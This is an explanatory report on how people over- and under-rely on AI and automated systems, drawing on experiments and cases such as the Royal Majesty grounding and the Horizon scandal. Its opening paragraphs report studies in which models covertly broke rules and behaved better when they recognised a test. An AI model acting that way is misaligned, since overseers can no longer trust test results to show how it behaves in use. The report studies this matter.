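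A model's behaviour can also depend on whether it is in a test, without anyone having planned it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. After the training, OpenAI's o3 model did this in 0.4 per cent of test cases, down from 13 per cent. But the possibility of being in a test also came up more often in the trained models' reasoning, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

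Anthropic reported the same month that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being in a test in about 13 per cent of the conversations from one automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, its misbehaviour increased in some cases. The model may have been waiting for an opportunity, as Sobel's hostile adviser does, or it may simply have learned different habits for situations that look like tests. Either explanation makes a clean record in testing weaker evidence of how the model will behave at work.

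## How far do people over-rely on current AI systems?

Most experiments on this question give people advice from a language model, make some of it wrong, and count how often people follow it. The results show how people treat wrong answers, but they are a poor guide to how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers choose the error rate and usually set it far above a current model's.

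### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people each answered seven trick questions. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Participants with access to a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

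In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those who had it got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it (77 out of 100, against 65), and receiving more wrong answers did not significantly lower their confidence.

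The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the harm, because many of these people would have given the same wrong answer on their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first had the right answer and then gave it up for wrong advice. Shaw and Nave's participants did not record a first answer, so their results allow only a rough estimate of this. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the questions, but participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8 per cent of them. If accuracy on the other questions was unaffected, wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by about 27 per hundred consultations.

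Averaged over this chatbot's right and wrong answers, participants still did slightly better than people working alone, getting about 51 per cent of the questions right compared with 46 per cent. On these figures, a chatbot would have raised scores if it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. But the questions were hard, and the same bad advice would do more damage in a task that people usually get right.

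The third experiment tested whether people would resist wrong advice if they had a reason to. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they were right. The figures without a chatbot come from one question per person.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
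| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong advice rejected, after consulting | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Pay and feedback doubled the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected. They also made people much better at answering the questions alone, so the accuracy gap between working alone and receiving wrong advice did not close. It was about 12 points without pay and feedback and 19 points with them. People who received both gained nothing on average from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the pay from that of the feedback.

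Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own judgement. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps reasoning. The experiments measured people's answers but not how closely they scrutinised the AI's, so someone who worked through the problem, fell for the trick and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having followed it, even though she reached the answer herself. Cognitive surrender is also not a synonym for overreliance, since Shaw and Nave write that it is not inherently irrational and that deferring to a system more accurate than you are can be best.

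### When "I don't know" disappears

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people who are unsure still decline to answer when an AI is available. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They could leave any question blank or say that they didn't know.

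The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. The results therefore show how readily people defer to an AI, but not what usually happens when they use one. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest but were often right on the others.

The table shows how often participants declined to answer. In the experiments with money at stake, some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

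| Experiment | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money: without AI | Money: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b, recorded answers | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2, confidence also measured | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3, reminder of the stakes at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice appears automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, they were correct 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. If the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge, the number of correct answers could not have fallen, so some people must have given up correct answers they knew or would have guessed. In the second experiment, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 for people with the AI and 29.6 for people without it.

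Participants' failure to say "I don't know" is less irrational than it looks. Someone who gets an answer from a source she thinks is reliable has less reason to say she doesn't know. With ten cents to win or lose, answering made sense if the chance of being right was above 50 per cent, and participants with the AI and money at stake put their confidence at 73.5 on average. Their decision to answer was consistent with their beliefs, but they were wrong to believe that a chatbot would know what vehicle a character drives in a little-known Italian comedy.

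The averages in the second experiment imply that participants who could lose money lost about 38 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 8 cents without it. Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.93 questions instead of 5.44, and their share of correct answers rose from 10 to 17 per cent. Similar gains appeared in the third and fourth experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined to answer, but they found no sign of this.

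The study didn't record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere. It also notes that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. Doing so would then be less harmful, but people might be even less willing to decline to answer.

### Checking a machine's work

Film trivia and trick questions are unlike most jobs, but *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task that people do for pay, correcting data that a machine has extracted from documents. Each of the 2,784 participants saw ten tables from company reports. Every table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was right. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of errors that language models had made on the same documents.

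The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how people treated the other seven. This is some evidence against the idea that people form trust from a short record. But nobody told the participants whether the early suggestions were right, so anyone who missed the errors would have thought all three were correct.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, as one would expect when rejecting takes more work. They accepted more wrong figures but wrongly rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was about the same. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence and most people could expect not to win it.

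Accuracy depended much more on the type of error. People caught 82 per cent of mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction about purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of people handled it correctly. Missing a swapped digit is overreliance by the narrow definition, because comparing two numbers would have exposed it. People who missed the conceptual errors may have checked as well as they could.

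Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more negative views of AI were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct figures. Shaw and Nave similarly found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. However, four of the last seven suggestions in the annotation task were wrong, which favoured suspicious participants. If the system had been wrong only once in a thousand times, the sceptics might have done worse than everyone else.

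### Doctors with faulty advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the annotation experiment and a randomised trial of physicians in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

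Physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those with the faulty set. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. Only half of the cases in the faulty set contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the drop in first-choice accuracy on the cases with errors would be about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

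Training did not make these physicians immune to faulty AI advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all of them had received it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the physicians given faulty advice may have done no worse overall than they would have done alone.

### Invented cases and approved commands

Some people have filed court documents without checking that the cases an AI cited exist, even though a lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes and citing a fake one can bring a fine and public embarrassment. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with material that an AI had invented. By the spring of 2026 it listed more than 1,000 decisions from around the world, many involving people who represented themselves.

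The count shows that the problem continued after the first lawyers were publicly punished in 2023. It can't show what share of people who use AI for legal work fail to check its output, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. It misses invented cases that no one noticed, and it can grow because more people use AI or because judges have started looking for such cases. A litigant without a lawyer may also not have known that a chatbot could invent a case, or where to look one up.

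Programmers who use coding agents decide many times a day whether to check the agent's work. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands, and it may ask permission before each step. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of these requests. A separate Anthropic analysis, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users.

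A high approval rate does not show that users approve requests without reading them. If 93 per cent of the requests were harmless, a programmer who read every one could still approve 93 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, which can be a sensible way to spend limited attention. Finding overreliance in such data would require knowing which approved steps were harmful and whether the user could have seen the harm.

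People rarely challenge chatbots in conversation. Al Jadeed's *40 million messages: what do people ask ChatGPT?* reports on a Rutgers University study of about 74,000 Americans over a year. Users objected to an answer in 1.6 per cent of the conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for evidence in 0.22 per cent. The researchers caution that the sample may not represent American users. The figures also miss people who checked an answer on another website without telling the chatbot.

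A wrong output can also damage the knowledge a person would need to catch it. *Artificial intelligence is quietly rewriting human memories*, from Channel 24, describes an experiment by Mattea Sim of Georgetown University. In it, 331 people watched an animation of a car hitting a pedestrian and then read an AI's report of the accident. Of those whose report named the wrong road sign, 45 per cent remembered the sign correctly, compared with almost 84 per cent of those who read an accurate report. A clear notice that a machine had written the report did not protect them. A supervisor who reads an AI's summary before recalling what she saw may therefore have no independent memory to check it against.

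### Good advice that people ignore

Long before chatbots, psychologists had evidence that people can also rely too little on machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose whether to stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

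In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people who made an estimate and then received advice moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

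The two findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no experience of the algorithm, while the aversion appeared in people who had seen it fail. People may expect a lot of a machine at first and then lose trust in it over mistakes they would forgive in a person.

Radiologists, too, can under-rely on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's estimates of the chance that a chest X-ray showed various conditions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet on average its estimates did not improve their diagnoses. They gave the estimates too little weight compared with their own information. The radiologists in Dratsch's study followed wrong suggestions too readily, so radiologists don't consistently over-rely or under-rely on AI.

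*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) also found that physicians made poor use of good advice. In a trial with 50 American physicians, those who could use a language model on written cases did not reason significantly better than those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. Some of the difference may reflect prompting skill rather than physicians rejecting the model's advice, since the researchers wrote careful prompts for the model, while the physicians had to write their own. In the Pakistani trial, by contrast, the recommendations were ready for the physicians to read.

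Bail judges in the United States often see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or commit another crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied cases in which judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm in those cases, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent did better, which suggests that some judges have information that the algorithm lacks, or use information more skilfully.

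*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks such as writing showed gains. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

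These experiments predate the language models of 2025 and 2026, and most tested systems that gave a label or a score. As AI improves, it will outperform the person using it on more tasks. If the pattern holds, people will ignore more good advice on those tasks, even while they follow most of it.

### Agreement that adds nothing

Advice can also mislead someone by agreeing with her. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) announces a mathematical framework from MIT that predicts when an AI assistant will improve a person's decisions and when it will worsen them. One of the two biases it includes is correlation neglect, the tendency to treat two opinions as independent when they rest on the same information.

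Suppose the clerk reads a delivery note and concludes that a bill is 80 per cent likely to be genuine, which is odds of 4 to 1. The program also marks the bill as genuine. If the program used separate evidence of the same strength, the odds should rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But if it used only the same delivery note, they should stay at 4 to 1. If she overlooks that they relied on the same note, she will think the chance of a problem is one in seventeen when it is really one in five.

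Experiments that count how often people switch to wrong advice can easily miss cases where a person and the machine make the same error from the start. The person has no reason to switch, and the agreement makes her less likely to check. According to the Sky News Arabia article *AI agrees with you, and may make you more confident in a wrong decision*, one framework implies that when the overlap between person and machine is large and the person ignores it, the two together can do worse than either alone.

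The other bias is trusting the AI more or less than its ability warrants. The researchers applied their framework to people's answers to questions about physics, mathematics and moral dilemmas. AI help raised accuracy overall, and adjusting people's trust to the right level added a further 2.6 percentage points. Infobae, in *MIT created a model that predicts when AI improves a human decision* (2026), reports that participants tended to underuse the AI where it could help them. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment showed both biases, giving the AI too little weight and ignoring how far its information overlapped with their own.

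### What decides which error appears

People with the same habits can mostly over-rely or mostly under-rely on a machine, depending on how often it is right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 7.3 per cent of its correct answers and accepted 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. The table applies those rates to chatbots of different accuracy, per 1,000 consultations.

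| Chatbot's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 399 | 37 |
| 90% | 80 | 66 |
| 99% | 8 | 72 |

When the AI is right 50 per cent of the time, nearly all of the mistakes are overreliance. Above about 92 per cent accuracy, people would reject more correct answers than they accepted wrong ones. The rates would probably change with accuracy, since people who met fewer errors might reject fewer answers, so the table can't be used to predict behaviour with a better model. But it shows why researchers who make the AI wrong half the time will find overreliance almost regardless of who takes part.

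How much people rely on AI also depends on whether they already have an answer of their own. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, less than they should. Radiologists and judges have a view and reasons for it. Most people asked about the turtle in the cartoon have neither, so they have nothing to weigh against the AI's answer.

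How people respond to a machine's errors seems to depend on what they can do about them. Dietvorst's participants had to accept or reject a model's forecasts as a whole, and those who had seen it err tended to abandon it. Shaw and Nave's participants could work through each question. With pay and feedback, they rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and also followed slightly more of its correct ones (92.2 per cent, against 87.6). They had become a little better at telling the two apart, rather than just trusting the chatbot less. The clerk could do the same with an invoice if she had time to open it. If she only learns that the program made a mistake somewhere last month, she can do little but trust all of its marks a bit less.

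## Under what conditions does reliance become dangerous?

Relying on a program that errs once in a thousand payments is usually sensible. It becomes dangerous when an error is likely to go unnoticed and do a lot of damage. Seven conditions seem to make that more likely:

1. Failures cluster in unfamiliar situations. The clerk's program makes most of its mistakes on new kinds of invoice, where its record is a poor guide.
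2. The supposed check draws on the same source as the machine. She compares the mark with the program's own summary.
3. The person who warns has less standing than the machine. A temporary worker in the warehouse reports that the goods never came, and she believes the screen.
4. The checker does not bear the loss. A wrong payment costs the company far more than it costs her.
5. The skill to take over has faded. After three years of pressing "pay", she has forgotten how to match an invoice to an order.
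6. Many people depend on one system. A hundred companies use the same program, so one fault reaches all of them.
7. Someone gains from misplaced trust. The seller knows about a fault and keeps quiet.

In the earlier calculation, unfamiliar situations make an error more likely, shared sources and faded skill make people less likely to catch it, and wide use of one system increases the loss. The other three conditions mostly affect whether anyone looks for an error or acts on a warning.

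### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot steered by the Global Positioning System (GPS). According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the first failure occurred about 52 minutes into the voyage, when the cable to the GPS antenna came apart at its connector.

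Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed since the last known point but ignores the sideways push of wind and current. The ship drifted west at about half a mile an hour, and at 10.25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The error had lasted about 33 and a half hours, longer than the 24 in Lee and See's account.

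The receiver did give a warning, a one-second chirp followed by the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had never connected it to a louder alarm. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark because they expected a receiver without satellite data to send blanks.

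The officers' other safeguards all depended on the same information. An alarm would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the master required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS.

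Loran-C, an independent radio system with transmitters on land, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 that evening and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, they should have been more than ten miles apart by then. The board concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

The officers had some reason to trust the GPS. It had worked well for about three years, and its earlier failures had been obvious because the radar map jumped about and the alarm usually sounded. They had come to treat the alarm as the main sign of a failure and to ignore the letters on the receiver. When the GPS failed quietly on this voyage, they took the silence to mean that the position was right.

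The ship then passed several signs that it was off course. At about 6.45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the shipping lane. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Sunset glare kept him from identifying it by eye, and he didn't tell the master this. After 8.30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He also told the master he had seen the next buoy when he hadn't. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Minutes before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and again the second officer took no action.

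Two fishing boats also saw the ship, and at 8.42 one of them radioed a cruise ship at their position. The NTSB could not establish that the second officer heard the call, though people sometimes retell it as another warning that the crew ignored. The calls did not sound urgent and gave a position some 17 miles from where he believed he was. The board found it reasonable that he did not respond.

The officer seems to have discounted the lookouts' reports mainly because he trusted the map on his screen. Their lower standing may also have played a part, but he explained away the missing buoy too, and he had looked for that himself. The officers were aboard and would have shared the danger if the hull had opened, so even people who bear the whole risk of an error may not look for it.

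### The Post Office and its accounting system

Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of Britain's post office branches and had to make good any shortfalls in their accounts. From 1999 the Post Office recorded those accounts in a computer system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as theft. Sub-postmasters who rang the helpline have said staff told them nobody else had the problem.

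An auditor could count the cash in a branch, but he compared it with a figure from Horizon. A sub-postmaster who disputed that figure had no access to the records that might have proved it wrong.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon's data. Kahn and colleagues put the figure at 736, and others at more than 700. The lower figures mainly count the Post Office's own prosecutions, while the higher one includes cases that other prosecutors brought.

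Mayer Brown also reports only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after an early version of Horizon came into use. The yearly rate rose about sevenfold. The new system could have been exposing old thefts or reporting false shortfalls, and the Post Office had good reason to find out which. One sub-postmaster who blames the computer may well be lying, but a shared fault becomes much more likely when dozens who have never met report the same thing. Only someone who puts the reports together will see this.

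In 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that errors in the Post Office's Horizon software could have caused apparent shortfalls. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He found that some senior employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair, and that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

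A change in the law made it harder to challenge computer evidence in England and Wales. Until 2000, prosecutors could use a computer record only if they showed that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office objected that prosecutions might fail on a technicality and, according to the Law Gazette, "got its way". The Law Commission recommended repealing the rule in 1997, and Parliament did so. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

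Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* argues that defendants usually could not overcome this presumption, because software faults can be hard to see and the sub-postmasters had no means of finding them. Seema Misra ran a branch in Surrey. Her defence argued at trial that Horizon might be at fault, but the jury convicted her in 2010. She went to prison while pregnant, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

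The Ministry of Justice disagrees about how much the presumption mattered. According to BCS, the British professional body for computing, the ministry blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. This argument has some merit, because under the old rule a signed certificate could serve as proof that a computer worked, and the Post Office could probably have found someone to sign one. But a prosecutor has less reason to look for faults when the court presumes the computer is right, so the presumption and the concealment probably made each other worse.

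The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform between January and April 2025 in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). One question was whether to treat text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software generates. Later that year, the Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* still described the presumption as current law. In September 2026 the ministry listed the call for evidence as closed.

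The Post Office had a lot to lose if people stopped trusting Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that it spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving the system was at fault. Its managers had stronger motives to dismiss a warning than the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did, and had years to investigate one.

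### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar. Each can be set to identify targets and fire unless a person stops it, or to have its operators take these steps. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the Army and Navy chose to use similar automation differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training relied on rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, so a person had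 confirmed the wrong target.

An operator's confirmation adds little safety if the operator's only evidence is the system's own label for the target. A later review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules did not suit its mission in Iraq.

The Navy's training put more responsibility on people. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and a 1991 manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. But the same manual told them to assume that an aircraft was hostile if it gave no correct response and time was short. Training can therefore teach people to doubt the machine without making them slower to fire.

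In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack. If the crew had relied on the system's data, the passengers would probably have lived.

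These cases can't establish which doctrine is safer, because they happened 15 years apart in different kinds of fighting, and nobody has compared them with the number of times each system identified a target correctly. The cases are better evidence that training affects which way people err. The *Vincennes* also doesn't fit the seven conditions well. Stress and lack of time seem to have mattered more, and they can make people misread a machine that is right.

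### Does regular use of AI make doctors worse without it?

A person can take over from a machine only if they can still do the work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun to use an AI tool that highlights possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

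Before the centres introduced AI, doctors performing colonoscopies found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

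The study was observational, however, and other things changed too. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. Even with the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials generally find that such tools raise detection, so workload or a change in patients may explain part of the fall.

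If the doctors did get worse, the study can't show whether they lost the skill of recognizing growths or the habit of searching for them. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. But a doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may scan the screen less actively when the box is gone, and might recover quickly.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 is a more severe but less clear example. Ice disrupted the aircraft's speed readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and it fell into the sea. Kahn and colleagues describe a concern that Airbus's protective automation had eroded pilots' skills by leaving them few chances to handle such situations. The aircraft also gave the pilots so many alerts that it was hard to tell what was happening, so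 skilled pilots might have struggled too. But lost skill explains very little in the *Royal Majesty* case. The second officer knew how to use Loran-C and could have seen Nantucket just by switching his radar to a longer range.

### Petrov and the missile alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more and gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

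In most of the cases so far, people trusted a machine and dismissed a warning about it. In Petrov's case, the machine gave the warning, and he was right to dismiss it. Advice to take every warning seriously would have been dangerous to follow, at least if that meant reporting an attack.

Stanislav Petrov had reasons to doubt the 1983 satellite warning of five American missiles. The warning system was new, and he did not think it was fully reliable. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since firing five would invite retaliation without destroying the Soviet forces. Ground radar, which did not depend on the satellites, showed no missiles. That was weak evidence in the first few minutes, because radar can't detect a missile below the horizon, but it grew stronger as time passed.

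His reasoning can be expressed as odds, as with the clerk's notices earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, that the system would certainly detect one, and that it gave a false alarm of this kind on one night in 1,000. The alarm would then be true about 1 per cent of the time. If only one attack in ten would begin with so few missiles, the chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. If the system gave such a false alarm only once in a million nights, an attack would be about as likely as not, by the same calculation.

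The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* also had a source that conflicted with his machine. He expected a buoy, did not see one, and decided that the radar must have missed it. Petrov checked radar for missiles, found none, and took that as evidence against the satellite warning. He had a poor opinion of the satellite system and an independent idea of what a real attack would look like.

Most of what people know about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, when he knew how the night had ended. He also said that his chances of being right had been about fifty-fifty. The case shows that someone in his position could have good grounds for disbelief, but one correct decision can't show how often officers with the same doubts would be right.

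### Which conditions do the cases support?

The table shows how far each condition was present in the three best-documented cases of people relying on a machine that was wrong.

| Condition | *Royal Majesty* | Horizon | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in unfamiliar situations | Yes: the GPS failed silently | Unclear | Probably: rules and software did not suit the mission |
| Check shares the machine's source | Yes | Yes | Probably |
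| Warner has less standing | Partly: the lookouts | Yes | No evidence |
| Checker doesn't bear the loss | No | Yes | Yes: the aircrews died |
| Skill has faded | No clear sign | No clear sign | Weak training, which is different |
| Many depend on one system | One ship | Yes | Several batteries |
| Someone gains from misplaced trust | No clear sign | Yes | No evidence |

Like the airline crashes in the safety board's 1994 review, these cases drew attention because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how common a feature is where nothing went wrong. Suppose that in 80 per cent of workplaces, the people who might raise an alarm have less standing than the machine. About 80 per cent of accidents would then happen in such workplaces even if standing had no effect on safety. Other passenger ships sailed with the same type of autopilot as the *Royal Majesty*, but there is no count of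 how many had their GPS set up in the same way and arrived safely.

Comparing two readings from the same faulty data can't reveal the fault, so the argument against checks that share a source doesn't depend on a count of cases. The evidence on the effect of standing is also fairly good, because it includes simulator studies of captains and first officers and experiments on obedience as well as accidents. Those studies and experiments concern human authorities, so their results partly carry over to machines.

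A machine's good record is a weaker reason to trust it in unfamiliar situations, but it is easy to call any situation unfamiliar after the machine has failed in it. To avoid that, someone would have to say beforehand which conditions the record doesn't cover and then count the failures. There is also a sound argument that reliance is more dangerous when the people who trust the machine don't bear the losses from its errors. Horizon fits this argument, but the *Royal Majesty* shows that people can rely too much on a machine even when they would bear the losses themselves. Mosier and colleagues' attempt to make pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect either.

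A system's failure does more damage when many people depend on it. Shared dependence may also make each person check less, if they assume that others would have noticed a fault, but this is conjecture. It could instead make faults easier to detect, because more users produce more reports, provided that somebody collects them. Horizon's users did report problems, but the Post Office dealt with each report separately.

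That fading skill causes accidents is still a conjecture, supported here by one observational study and a crash with several other explanations. Horizon and the credit ratings before 2008 support the idea that people who gain from misplaced trust will protect it. But they were two of the most notorious scandals of their time, so we can't tell from them how often sellers and employers with the same motive behave honestly.

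## What gets people to check again?

Telling people that a machine can be wrong does little by itself, as Skitka's experiment showed. The remedies below instead change something about the work, such as when the advice arrives, how long a check takes or what people earn.

If a remedy only makes people more suspicious, they will rely on the machine too little instead of too much. A fair test of a remedy therefore has to count both the correct advice people reject and the wrong advice they accept.

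### Deciding before seeing the advice

If the clerk had to enter "pay" or "hold" before the program's mark appeared, she would have to open the invoice. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think before deciding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and a pause before accepting a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

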